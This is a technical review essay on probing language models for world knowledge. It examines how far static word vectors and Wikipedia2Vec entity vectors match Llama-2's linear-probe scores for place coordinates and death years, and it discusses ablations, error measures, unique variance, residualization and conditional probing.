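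Barenholtz acknowledged that the datasets were small and that choosing cities by hand for their presence in the vocabulary might have favoured easy ones, but took such a strong signal from so little training data as a sign that it was robust. This is a reasonable argument that the vectors contain some geography, which Konkol and colleagues had already shown, but it doesn't establish how much they contain compared with Llama-2.

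The same caution applies to the properties that the probe predicted poorly. R² for elevation, population and GDP per capita was close to zero or negative, and Barenholtz suggested that a property is recoverable if it shapes which words occur together. But Gupta and colleagues had predicted GDP per capita for countries almost as well as they had predicted location. Results for countries may not hold for cities, and as Barenholtz notes, a low score on a sample this small does not show that the information is missing.

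The revised version, from October 2026, replaces the analysis of the small set of cities with an analysis of the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark released. It refers to a set of 272 cities, so the set had apparently grown between versions.

### The released places and people

Barenholtz used Gurnee and Tegmark's train–test split and R² measure, and scored each kind of vector on the names with at least one word in its vocabulary. The Llama-2 scores below are Gurnee and Tegmark's published scores, which cover every name.

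| Input | Latitude | Longitude | Both coordinates | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.469 | 0.526 | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| Word2Vec | 0.547 | 0.573 | 0.560 | 0.421 |
| fastText | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.590 | 0.574 |
| Llama-2-7B | – | – | 0.881 | 0.785 |
| Llama-2-70B | – | – | 0.911 | 0.835 |

Averaged word vectors explain about half of the variance in places and dates. Llama-2-7B outperforms fastText, the best of the three, by 0.29 for coordinates and 0.21 for year of death. The 70B model outperforms it by 0.32 and 0.26.

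GloVe's score for latitude was 0.71 on the small set of cities but is 0.47 here, although the probe has more than 300 times as many training examples. These places must be much harder for word vectors. They include lakes, stations and buildings, many of which have no word of their own, whereas a large city's name usually occurs thousands of times in the training text. Llama-2 scored 0.88 on this harder set. Comparing that with the best March score would suggest that the language model adds nothing, but on the same dataset it adds at least 0.29.

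The choice of vectors matters more for dates than for places. Llama-2-7B beats Word2Vec by 0.36 on year of death, but beats fastText by only 0.21. The training text may explain the difference. The best-known Word2Vec vectors, which Liétard and colleagues used, were trained on Google News, and newspapers rarely mention people such as medieval bishops. If Barenholtz used the same vectors, many of the names would have appeared in few or misleading contexts. fastText can also use the spelling of a rare surname.

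Fixed vectors could do better than any of these scores. Barenholtz calls the scores a lower bound because averaging ignores word order and mixes up different things that share a name. Konkol and colleagues' results also suggest there is room for improvement. Their best vectors came from LSA, which is not among Barenholtz's three, and training GloVe on more text cut its average error by a fifth.

It is less clear how much of the 0.5 or 0.6 comes from word co-occurrence. Counts of short character sequences, which contain no co-occurrence information, do about as well as fastText on both datasets, and Llama-2-7B's averaged input embeddings are in the same range. With this many labelled names, the probe may need only a distinct vector for each word.

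One could separate the two sources by replacing every word's GloVe vector with a random vector of 300 numbers and rerunning the probe. If the score stayed near 0.5, word co-occurrence would explain little of GloVe's success on this dataset. If it fell to 0.3, co-occurrence would account for the other 0.2. The word vectors are a valid baseline in either case, because a model has to beat 0.59 before its score is evidence of what its layers do. But the small studies are better evidence that associations between words are enough to produce a map, because their test names shared no words with the training names.

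### Which words carry the signal?

To find the associations behind the scores, Barenholtz compared every word in GloVe's vocabulary with the vectors of 33,500 places and measured how each word's similarity to a place varies with the place's latitude or longitude. The words with the strongest correlations include British spellings, terms related to the tropics and the names of US universities.

These words indicate position only indirectly. A text that spells "colour" with a "u" is more likely to be about somewhere in Britain or the Commonwealth than about Ohio, which narrows down the longitude. In the March version, Barenholtz found a similar pattern for the average temperature of cities. "Dengue" and "tropical" were close to the warm cities, and "skiing" and "chemist" were close to the cold ones. "Chemist" presumably marks a region, since a chemist's work has nothing to do with cold weather.

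Some of the signal may come from the names rather than the places. "Railway" is the usual British word for what Americans call a "railroad", so its vector is bound to resemble those of words with British spellings, and the released dataset has many British railway stations. Barenholtz chose the words from the whole vocabulary for their extreme correlations and treats the list as descriptive, without claiming statistical significance.

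A correlation does not show that the probe relies on these words. To test that, Barenholtz removed whole categories of meaning from the vectors. For the category of country names, the method takes the vectors of words such as "France" and "Kenya" and finds the main directions in which they vary, up to 20 of them. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $U$, at right angles to each other and of length 1, then each place's vector $v$ becomes

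$$v' = v - UU^{\top}v$$

The altered vectors have no component along any of those directions. Barenholtz then fitted a new probe to them and measured how far R² fell.

On the small set of cities, removing the country-name directions lowered R² for latitude from 0.71 to 0.30. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it far less (Z = 25.9 for the difference). When Barenholtz removed six categories at once, which took out 105 of the 300 dimensions, R² fell to 0.27, whereas removing 105 random dimensions lowered it by only 0.05. The March version concluded that country names, climate terms and words for regions carry most of the geographic signal.

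That conclusion did not hold for the released places. Removing the directions of country names lowered R² for latitude by 0.095, from 0.47, while removing the directions of random words lowered it by 0.032.

| Category removed from GloVe | Latitude: drop | Matched random words | Longitude: drop | Matched random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country names | 0.095 | 0.032 | 0.091 | 0.055 |
| Regions and continents | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
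| Climate and weather | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Culture and language | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.029 |
| Cardinal directions | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| Economic terms | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

Country names still matter most, but removing them now lowers the latitude score by a fifth, compared with more than half before. Subtracting the drop caused by removing random words leaves a drop of 0.063, or 13%. Removing the words for north, south, east and west had no more effect than removing random words.

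The amount of training data probably explains most of the difference. A probe trained on 80 cities could find only the strongest geographic pattern in the vectors, and it had too few examples to find another once that pattern was removed. With about 27,000 training places, the probe could still pick up geography from hundreds of weaker patterns in the remaining 280 dimensions.

The revision also uses a stricter comparison, testing each category against 200 sets of random words matched for number, frequency, capitalization and vector length. In March, Barenholtz had compared removing the 20 country-name directions with removing 20 random directions. Of the 300 directions in the vectors, 20 random ones hold on average 20/300, or 7%, of the variance, while the country-name directions hold 17% of the variance in the released places. Removing 17% of the variance is likely to reduce a probe's performance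 more than removing 7%, whatever the directions mean, so the March comparison exaggerated the importance of country names.

### Why the signal is so spread out

Karkada and colleagues offer a theory that would explain both the probe's success and its resistance to these removals. They assume that how often two place names or two dates occur together depends only on the distance between them. For example, "1914" would occur near "1918" as often, relative to chance, as "1814" near "1818". They found that this holds fairly well for months and years in real text.

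For words at equal intervals along a line, the assumption fixes the shape of the word vectors. Let $x$ run from −1 for the earliest year to 1 for the latest, and let co-occurrence fall off exponentially with the gap between two years. Karkada and colleagues prove that the first principal component of the vectors is then proportional to $\sin(kx)$, where $k$ lies between π/2 and π. The slower the fall, the closer $k$ is to π/2. A probe that saw only this one component would reach

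$$R^2 = \frac{\left(\int_{-1}^{1} x \sin(kx)\,dx\right)^2}{\int_{-1}^{1} x^2\,dx \;\int_{-1}^{1} \sin^2(kx)\,dx}$$

which is 0.99 for $k = \pi/2$ and 0.61 for $k = \pi$. At the first value the component rises steadily from the earliest year to the latest and is nearly a timeline already. At the second it bends back at both ends, and the probe needs further components, which are faster waves, to straighten it. In the related case of a line that closes into a loop, Karkada and colleagues show that the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/r$ when the probe has $r$ components. For positions on a surface it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{r}$, so a map takes more components than a timeline of the same accuracy.

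The waves follow from compressing a table of word pairs in which nearby things occur together, so this argument does not require a system that represents time or space as such. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models, for years and for the 48 contiguous US states. These are easier cases than Gurnee and Tegmark's, because the words are themselves dates and states. The exact formulas require even spacing, which the states lack, so Karkada and colleagues compared the state results with patterns computed numerically from a model in which only distance matters.

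The theory attributes the weak effect of removing country names to the many other words that carry geographic information. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the table for English Wikipedia, then computed word vectors of 1,000 numbers. The months, excluding "May" because it has other uses, still formed a circle in the right order. The order survived because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" often appears with December and "beach" with August. They expect the same of geography, because much of the vocabulary is more common in writing about some regions than others. Removing 20 of 300 directions would take out only part of such a signal.

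The result was different for maps in an earlier experiment. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* controlled how often city names occurred together and found that ordinary distributional models needed this direct co-occurrence to reproduce a map, although a model that stores individual instances of text did not need it. Months and cities may differ, or the texts in that experiment may have contained too few other words associated with particular regions. Deleting the co-occurrences of place names from the Wikipedia table, as Karkada and colleagues did for months, would be a direct test.

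### The four sets without a score

Barenholtz tested the world places and the historical figures but not the other four sets that Gurnee and Tegmark built, which cover US places, New York City, entertainment and news headlines. More recent work has not tested static word vectors on those four sets either. Karkada and colleagues used their own lists, and Feuerstein and colleagues used commercial embedding models from companies such as OpenAI and Google rather than static word vectors.

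Word vectors could compare well with Llama-2-7B on New York, because the model scores only 0.22 there, well below a regression on the characters in the names. For headlines, the text alone is enough to score about 0.45, and an average of word vectors keeps most of the vocabulary that makes this possible. However, vectors from before 2020 have no entry for "Covid", the most useful word for dating a headline from that year.

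The entertainment set would be the most informative, because the probe's training data has no labels for the creators in the test and the wording of the names alone seems to score no more than about 0.15. Word vectors might still date a song by a singer missing from that data, because the singer's name appears near words like "disco" or "grunge". Llama-2-7B scores 0.79 on this set. If word vectors scored close to that, these co-occurrences would have to be the reason, since the wording of the names explains so little.

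## What changes when the static vector belongs to the right place or person?

Averaging word vectors mixes up places that share a name. Iowa and Missouri each have a Dallas County, about 450 km apart. Both get the same average for "Dallas County", so any probe must predict the same location for both. Adding the state separates them, but a third of the average still comes from "Dallas", and most writing about Dallas concerns the city in Texas. According to *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026), 17.1% of the 51,249 place names in one knowledge graph belong to more than one place. Among the American names, 55.6% belong to at least two American places.

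A language model that recognizes the right Dallas County could beat averaged word vectors easily, even if it knew nothing about the county beyond the words people use near its name. To test this, Barenholtz added a stronger baseline with one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article.

### One vector per article

The vectors come from a tool that Yamada, Asai and colleagues (2018), in *Wikipedia2Vec*, built to learn vectors for words and articles together. Each item $o$, whether a word or an article, has a vector $V_o$ that the tool trains to predict the items found in its context:

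$$P(c \mid o) = \frac{\exp(V_o \cdot U_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(V_o \cdot U_{c'})}$$

Each item $c$ has a separate vector, $U_c$, for its role as context. Training raises this probability for pairs that occur together. Some pairs consist of a word and its neighbour, as in Word2Vec. Others consist of an article and a word near a link to that article. If a page says that Adel is the seat of Dallas County and links to the Iowa county, that county's vector moves towards those of "Adel" and "seat". The vector for Missouri's Dallas County stays where it is, because the link doesn't lead there. The remaining pairs are articles where either one links to the other, whatever the surrounding words.

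Wikipedia's editors normally link a name only the first time it appears on a page, so the tool adds the missing links if the page already links to the article or if the name has only one possible meaning. It ignores tables and infoboxes, the summary panels that usually give a place's coordinates or a person's dates.

### The scores

Barenholtz matched the places to articles by name and the historical figures by Wikidata ID. This gave 89% of places and 63% of figures an entity vector. All scores below come from probes trained and tested only on these matched items. The test sets contain 5,984 places and 4,707 figures. As a control, Barenholtz averaged Wikipedia2Vec's word vectors for the words in each name.

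| Input | Latitude R² | Longitude R² | Median error (km) | Year of death R² | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of word vectors | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

For coordinates, the difference in R² between the entity vectors and Pythia is 0.00 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.05), while Llama-2's R² is 0.11 higher than that of the entity vectors (0.07 to 0.24). For year of death, the entity vectors' R² is 0.07 higher than Pythia's (0.02 to 0.15), and the difference between the entity vectors and Llama-2 is 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.05).

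These intervals are wide for such large test sets because Barenholtz resampled whole countries and centuries instead of single items. That was the right choice because a probe that puts one Polish town too far west will probably do the same to the next, so a hundred Polish towns provide much less evidence than a hundred independent tests. The interval for the comparison with Pythia includes a deficit of 0.09, so the tie is only approximate.

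Barenholtz concludes that much of the language models' advantage over averaged word vectors comes from identifying which entity a name refers to. The control supports this only in part because, although it uses the same text and training run as the entity vectors, averaging has problems besides shared names. For example, "Fenway Park" is unambiguous, but its average lies halfway between "Fenway" and parks in general. The word vectors are also not trained on the pairs of linked articles, as the entity vectors are. The gain of 0.18 for latitude therefore combines the effects of identifying the place, having a vector for the whole name, and learning from links.

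### The same R² with twice the median error

Pythia and the entity vectors have almost the same R², but the median distance between the predicted and true locations is 1,192 km for Pythia and 2,448 km for the entity vectors.

For example, suppose two probes each predict the latitudes of five towns. The first misses every town by 10°, so its squared errors sum to 500. The second misses four towns by 5° and the fifth by 20°, so its squared errors also sum to 500 (4 × 25 + 400). If the latitudes have a variance of 500, the denominator of R² is 2,500 and both probes have an R² of 0.80. But the median error is 10° for the first probe and 5° for the second.

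Pythia's predictions are usually much closer than those from the entity vectors, but the R² is the same, so some of Pythia's errors must be larger, as with the probe that had one bad miss. The comparison is inexact because R² is calculated in degrees, and a degree of longitude covers half as many kilometres in Helsinki as at the equator. Barenholtz does not break the errors down, but a likely cause is that Pythia sometimes fails to recognize a place or confuses it with a namesake on another continent. The entity vectors cannot make this mistake because the matching has already picked the article. Their predictions are in roughly the right area but seldom close.

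In the control, replacing averaged word vectors with entity vectors lowers the root-mean-square error by about a quarter, but the median error by only 15%. The largest errors therefore shrink more than typical ones, as expected if identifying the place mostly prevents predictions on the wrong continent.

Llama-2 and the entity vectors also look less closely matched on year of death when compared by median error. Half of Llama-2's predictions are within 84 years of the actual year, compared with 109 years for the entity vectors. Barenholtz gives no intervals for the medians.

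People who evaluate software for locating place names in text have met the same problem. *A Pragmatic Guide to Geoparsing Evaluation* (2018) warns that a mean error hides the distribution and is distorted by outliers, and recommends reporting it with two other measures, one of which is the share of predictions within 161 km (100 miles). The median, in turn, stays the same however bad the worst half of the predictions gets. Gurnee and Tegmark used proximity error because an error of 500 km matters far more on the US East Coast than in Siberia. No one seems to have calculated proximity error for the entity vectors. Still, a map with a typical error of 2,448 km is a poor one, which is not apparent from an R² of 0.79.

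### Is it a fair baseline?

The most obvious objection is that each entity vector already belongs to the right place or person, while the language model has to work out which one the name means. For places, this advantage is smaller than it sounds. The released names are Wikipedia titles, which are unique, so in principle the name is enough to find the article. The model still has to recognize the name, which is not trivial. Sakata and colleagues found that early-layer vectors were enough to resolve which entity a mention referred to about 74% of the time, where chance is 50%. The advantage may be larger for historical figures, because the ID number distinguishes people who share a name and the model sees only the name.

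In other respects the entity vectors are at a disadvantage, since they are much shorter than Llama-2-7B's activations and learned from a single encyclopedia.

Wikipedia is also the source of the places dataset, though. This probably matters less for coordinates than for dates, because coordinates are mostly in the infoboxes, which the tool skips. The article text often gives a person's years of birth and death right after the name, so the year of death can be one of the words next to a link.

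The links themselves raise a harder problem, because articles about nearby places link to each other far more often than chance would predict. *Terabytes of Tobler* (Hecht and Moxley, 2009) examined links between articles about places in 22 language editions of Wikipedia. An article was about 245 times as likely to link to a place within 50 km as one random article was to link to another. The effect faded by about 650 km, beyond which places were less likely to be linked than random articles. Hecht and Moxley excluded links to countries and to regions such as Alaska, which tend to attract the most links, because a single point represents them badly.

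Wikipedia2Vec trains on such links directly. If a place's article links to the article on Iowa, the model trains the place's vector to predict that link, so the vector tends to have a large inner product with $U_{\text{Iowa}}$. A linear probe can associate that shared direction with Iowa's latitude. Something similar may happen with dates, because English Wikipedia has articles on individual years that list people who died in them. The article "1321", for example, links to Dante, who died that year.

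Links can carry this kind of information without any text. In *Neural Regression with Embeddings for Numerical Attribute Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*, Sapkota, Kamdem Teyou and colleagues (2026) used vectors trained only on relations such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany". On two sets of roughly 15,000 entities, a small neural network predicted latitude from these vectors with an average error of 2.6° and 1.7°, and longitude with 4.4° and 5.6°. Its average error for date of death was about 16 years on one set and 30 on the other. An older and simpler regression method did much worse on the first set, with errors of 8.5° for latitude and 25.6° for longitude, so a ridge probe might recover much less from links. These relations are also cleaner than Wikipedia's hyperlinks, which do not state how two articles are related.

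In *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information*, Runge and Hovy (2020) trained a simple classifier on Wikipedia2Vec vectors to predict the century and decade of a person's birth. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms and have a maximum of 100.

| Entity vectors | What they learned from | Birth century (5 options) | Birth decade (20 options) |
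|---|---|---|---|
| Ganea | words around mentions | 62.4 | 20.9 |
| BigGraph | types and relations | 44.3 | 13.7 |
| Wikipedia2Vec | words around mentions, and links | 89.4 | 37.4 |

Runge and Hovy credit the combination of context words and links to a person's contemporaries. The gap between 62.4 and 89.4 suggests that the links add a lot, but it doesn't measure how much, because the three methods also differ in other ways.

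Wikipedia2Vec's *Pretrained Embeddings* page offers a second set of 300-dimensional English vectors from the same April 2018 snapshot, trained without the pairs of linked articles. Yamada and colleagues found that leaving those pairs out lowered the correlation with human ratings of how related two entities are from 0.71 to 0.61. No one seems to have run the coordinate and date probes on this second set. If R² stayed near 0.8, the words around a name would be enough to explain the baseline's success. If it fell towards 0.65, that success would come largely from links made by editors who knew which places belong together, rather than from the word associations the baseline was meant to represent.

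### The missing items

Using probes trained on all the items, Barenholtz also found that items with an entity vector are easier to predict than the rest, whatever the input. Llama-2's R² for latitude is 0.89 on places with an entity vector and 0.70 on places without one. For year of death, it is 0.82 on people with a vector and 0.68 on people without one. The R² for averaged word vectors drops by about as much, so the ranking in the comparison is probably sound, but the scores are too high to represent the full dataset.

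The drop for historical figures is partly due to the narrower spread of death years among those without an entity vector (a standard deviation of 396 years, against 482 for those with one). If Llama-2's errors were the same size in both groups, this difference alone would lower its R² from 0.82 to 0.73.

The gap in coverage matters most for the tie on year of death, because that comparison leaves out more than a third of the figures. A baseline could use entity vectors where they exist and averaged fastText vectors, which score an R² of 0.47 on the remaining figures, for the rest. Weighting the two groups by size and variance gives this baseline an R² of roughly 0.71 on the whole set. The same calculation for Llama-2 gives 0.78, which matches its actual score. The difference therefore grows from 0.01 to about 0.07. Better vectors for the missing people, from another source, might shrink it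 again.

### What an existence proof can do

Barenholtz accepts that the comparison is unequal and calls the baseline "an existence proof". This is a sensible reading, because an existence proof doesn't require a fair comparison, only one example of a system that scores high without the thing in question. Here the system is a lookup table that does no computation on the name, yet a linear probe on its vectors reaches an R² of about 0.8 for both places and dates. A score of that size is therefore not enough, by itself, to show that a model has gone beyond fixed associations between an entity and the words and articles around it.

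The result does not show how Llama-2 gets its score. The model might recognize the name and then retrieve much the same associations, or it might do something quite different that scores about as well on dates. The result also does not rule out a map in the lookup table, so a defender of world models could reply that Wikipedia2Vec has learned some geography too. But if predicting neighbouring words and links is enough to produce a "world model", saying that Llama-2 has one is a much weaker claim than the one that made the original result interesting.

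The argument also applies only to scores that the table can match. For coordinates, Llama-2-7B's R² is 0.11 higher than the table's, with an interval that excludes zero, and its median error is less than a third of the table's. Llama-2-7B is also the largest model that Barenholtz tested, while the highest published score for the world places comes from a model ten times its size.

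## How should the surviving share be calculated?

Llama-2-7B's advantage over a baseline can look large or small depending on how it is calculated. On the world places that GloVe covers, Barenholtz got an average R² of 0.50 from GloVe and 0.88 from Llama-2-7B. A report could say that word vectors reach 57% of the model's R² (0.50/0.88), that the model is ahead by 0.38, or that the model explains 76% of the variance that GloVe leaves unexplained (0.38/(1 − 0.50)). All three are correct, but the first suggests a moderate improvement over word vectors, while the last suggests a different class of system.

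The table repeats the calculation for year of death and for the Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors, with latitude and longitude averaged for places.

| Baseline and target | Baseline R² | Llama-2-7B R² | R² matched | Gap | Cut in unexplained variance | Median error, baseline and Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, places | 0.50 | 0.88 | 57% | 0.38 | 76% | 3,480 and 758 km |
| GloVe, year of death | 0.50 | 0.78 | 64% | 0.28 | 56% | 175 and 95 years |
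| Entity vectors, places | 0.79 | 0.895 | 88% | 0.105 | 50% | 2,448 and 758 km |
| Entity vectors, year of death | 0.80 | 0.82 | 98% | 0.02 | 10% | 109 and 84 years |

The errors in the first row are for the places that also have an entity vector, where GloVe's average R² is slightly higher, at 0.515. Rounding affects the last row, because Barenholtz gives the difference as 0.01, which would make the cut in unexplained variance about 5%.

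The share matched and the gap both depend on how spread out the places are. Suppose the same two probes made errors of the same size on a set of places with half the variance. GloVe's unexplained share would double from 0.50 to 1.00 and Llama-2's from 0.12 to 0.24, so their R² would be 0 and 0.76. The share matched would drop from 57% to nothing and the gap would double. But Llama-2 would still remove 76% of GloVe's squared error, because the variance cancels out of that ratio:

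$$1 - \frac{1-R^2_{\text{model}}}{1-R^2_{\text{baseline}}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i^{\text{model}})^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i^{\text{baseline}})^2}$$

*How High Is 0.6?* reports the same quantity whenever its ceiling is 1. This quantity exaggerates small differences between good scores. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 removes half of the unexplained variance, and so does going from 0.79 to 0.895.

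None of these numbers is a good guide to typical errors. The entity vectors reach 88% of Llama-2's R² on places, but their median error is more than three times as large. A comparison should therefore give both R² scores, the gap, and an error in kilometres or years. Readers can calculate the ratios from the two scores, but not the other way around.

### Shared and unique variance

Two scores do not show whether the two inputs explain the same part of the variance. *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, a study of brain responses to pictures, notes that the weaker input may explain a subset of what the stronger one explains, or it may explain something the stronger one misses.

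To find out, one fits a third probe to both inputs together. Let $A$ stand for the activations and $S$ for the static vectors. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* gives the standard formulas:

$$U_A = R^2_{A,S} - R^2_S, \qquad U_S = R^2_{A,S} - R^2_A, \qquad \text{shared} = R^2_A + R^2_S - R^2_{A,S}$$

$U_A$ is what the activations add to the static vectors, and $U_S$ is what the static vectors add to the activations. Their difference equals the plain gap, $U_A - U_S = R^2_A - R^2_S$. The gap therefore equals $U_A$ if the static vectors add nothing, and understates $U_A$ otherwise.

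For GloVe and Llama-2 on places, the understatement cannot be large. With unlimited data, the joint R² must be at least 0.88, because the probe can ignore GloVe, and at most 1. The activations therefore add between 0.38 and 0.50 to GloVe's R².

Entity vectors and Llama-2 nearly tie on year of death, so how much each would add to the other is much less certain. If the two probes made the same errors, neither input would add much to the other. If their errors were uncorrelated, averaging their predictions would cut the unexplained variance to (0.20 + 0.18)/4, or about 0.095. The joint R² would then be at least 0.90, and each input would add roughly 0.1 to the other. Similar R² values are compatible with both cases, so they don't establish that the model has the same information as the entity vectors.

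Shared variance can also be negative, which makes it awkward to treat R² as a whole divided into parts. Suppose an activation holds a place's latitude plus noise with a quarter of the latitude's variance, and the baseline holds only that noise. The activation alone has an R² of 1/1.25 = 0.80, and the baseline alone has an R² of 0. Together they have an R² of 1, because the probe can subtract the noise. The activation's unique part is then 1, which exceeds its own R², and the shared part is 0.80 + 0 − 1 = −0.20. Statisticians call this suppression, and *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* warns that it can inflate estimates of unique variance.

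Neuroscientists use these calculations because they often predict brain activity from language models and need to know how much of that prediction simpler inputs can account for. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), sentence length, sentence position and static word embeddings together accounted for most of the brain activity that the language model GPT2-XL could predict. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared a model's layer 12 with its input embeddings (layer 0). Layer 12 explained significant unique variance in 46 brain regions, and layer 0 in none. This is the subset case, in which the later layer predicts everything the input embeddings can and more.

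### Removing what the static vectors predict

To account for the overlap, Barenholtz used a ridge regression to predict each activation from the item's static vector, subtracted the prediction, and gave a new probe only the remainder. This method is usually called *residualization*. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) uses it to remove known information from the vectors of speech models, and cites an earlier study that removed the context-independent part of ELMo's vectors.

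For Llama-2, removal lowered R² for the coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the coordinate and the static vectors. R² for year of death fell from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33. These drops are large given that the removed part held a third or less of the activations' variance, but they can be predicted almost exactly from scores that were already known.

To see why, centre all the variables so that they have a mean of zero, and write the activations as

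$$A = SB + \tilde{A}$$

where $SB$ is the best linear prediction of $A$ from $S$ and $\tilde{A}$ is the remainder. Least squares makes the remainder uncorrelated with $S$, because any correlation would allow a better prediction. A probe that receives $A$ and $S$ can produce exactly the same predictions as one that receives $\tilde{A}$ and $S$, since each pair can be rebuilt from the other by adding or subtracting $SB$. And because $\tilde{A}$ and $S$ are uncorrelated, the best joint prediction is the sum of the best prediction from each, and the variances of those predictions add up:

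$$\text{Var}(\hat{y}_{A,S}) = \text{Var}(\hat{y}_{S}) + \text{Var}(\hat{y}_{\tilde{A}})$$

Dividing by the variance of $y$ gives

$$R^2_{\tilde{A}} = R^2_{A,S} - R^2_S$$

The score after removal is therefore $U_A$, the activations' unique part. *ICare-DT* (2026), a paper on forecasting for intensive-care patients, proves the same result as a lemma. The result holds for unpenalized least squares in a whole population, so a ridge probe scored on a test set should follow it only approximately. In *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2022) explain that when a model is fitted with a penalty or scored on new data, its predictions and errors can be correlated, and R² is then not exactly a share of variance.

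If the static vectors add nothing to the activations, $R^2_{A,S}$ equals $R^2_A$, and the score after removal should equal the plain gap. The table compares the score after removal with the plain gaps to GloVe and Word2Vec on the same test items.

| Model and target | Full R² | Plain gap | R² after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, coordinates | 0.88 | 0.31–0.41 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Llama-2-7B, year of death | 0.78 | 0.28–0.36 | 0.29–0.33 |
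| Pythia-2.8B, coordinates | 0.76 and 0.79 | 0.22–0.29 | 0.20–0.29 |
| Pythia-2.8B, year of death | 0.70 | 0.20–0.28 | 0.21–0.25 |

The ends of the ranges differ by at most 0.04, so the test adds little to the plain gap. It does suggest that the activations contain the static vectors' information, but the scores had already limited the answer for GloVe and places to between 0.38 and 0.50.

It matters whether one also removes the static prediction from the target. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that this makes no difference to the regression's coefficients. It does change R², because the target then has less variance left to explain. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) gives the result, known as the partial R²:

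$$\frac{R^2_{A,S}-R^2_S}{1-R^2_S}$$

With a joint R² of 0.88 and a GloVe score of 0.50, removing the static part from both the activations and the target gives (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76. Removing it from the activations alone gives 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38. Two researchers could therefore run nearly the same test and correctly report scores that differ by a factor of two.

### What the controls rule out

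Barenholtz ran two controls on the removal. The first took random directions out of the activations until they had lost the same share of their variance, to check whether any loss of that size would lower the probe's performance as much. The second repeated the removal with the static vectors assigned to the wrong items, to check whether the regression itself caused the drop. Both controls left the probe's performance almost unchanged.

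The shuffled control was nearly certain to give this result. Shuffled vectors have no real relation to the activations, and 300 columns of noise can fit only about 300/26,800, or 1%, of the activations' variance in the training places. The control is still worth running because it would expose a mistake such as fitting the map on test items.

To show that word associations in particular are responsible, a control would need to use a rival source of the same accuracy, and neither control does. Suppose a linear regression on character counts scored 0.60 for coordinates. If the activations already held everything the counts could explain, removing the counts would leave about 0.28, even though spelling contains no word associations. Removing a code for each place's country should leave even less, since country predicts location better than GloVe does. A large drop shows that a baseline predicts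 the target and overlaps with the activations, but not where the model got its information.

### Appending the static vectors

Barenholtz looked more directly for information that the activations lack by putting the activations and static vectors on the same scale, joining them into one long vector and fitting a new probe. For Llama-2, the score stayed at 0.88 for both coordinates and at 0.78 for year of death. For Pythia, it stayed at 0.76 and 0.79 for the two coordinates and rose from 0.70 to 0.71 for year of death. $U_S$ is therefore 0.01 at most, and the plain gap is a good estimate of what the activations add to these vectors.

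There is a technical reason for caution. As Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out, ordinary ridge regression is badly suited to joint models because it applies one penalty to every input, while the best penalty depends on how many features an input has, how they are correlated and how well they predict. Here thousands of activation features share a penalty with only 300 static ones. Banded ridge regression gives each input its own:

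$$\lambda_A \lVert w_A \rVert^2 + \lambda_S \lVert w_S \rVert^2$$

Appending might show a slightly larger contribution from the static vectors. A much larger one is unlikely, because the scores after removal were also close to the plain gap. Appending could change the conclusion only for the entity vectors on year of death, where the gap is close to zero and the overlap is unknown.

### Conditional probing

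Conditional probing is the general form of this joint comparison. Hewitt and colleagues subtract the score obtained with the baseline alone from the score obtained with the baseline and activations together. The method works for any family of probes and any measure of performance, so it also covers tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, where R² doesn't apply.

The theory behind it comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They define the uncertainty about $y$ given $x$ as the lowest average log loss that any predictor in a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ can reach:

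$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid x) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

The usable information in $x$ is the amount by which knowing $x$ lowers this. Now let $\mathcal{V}$ contain the predictors that predict a normal distribution with variance ½ centered on a linear prediction $\hat{y}$. The density is proportional to $e^{-(y-\hat{y})^2}$, so the log loss is the squared error plus a constant. The lowest average squared error is the variance of $y$ without $x$, and the error of the best linear regression with it. The usable information is the difference between the two, which equals R² times the variance of $y$.

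Conditional usable information is then $(R^2_{A,S} - R^2_S)\,\text{Var}(y)$. Apart from the factor $\text{Var}(y)$, this equals $U_A$, so for a linear probe scored by R², conditional probing, unique variance and residualization all estimate the same quantity. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses the ridge version to measure how much a text adds to a time series in forecasting.

Hewitt and colleagues found a case where subtraction and conditional probing give different results. They probed ELMo for parts of speech and measured the information in bits. After they subtracted the input embeddings' score, the first layer scored 0.20 and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the first layer's lead had come from information that the second layer had lost but the embeddings still contained. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning made almost no difference. The appending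 test suggests that the same is true for world places and years of death at the layers Barenholtz selected.

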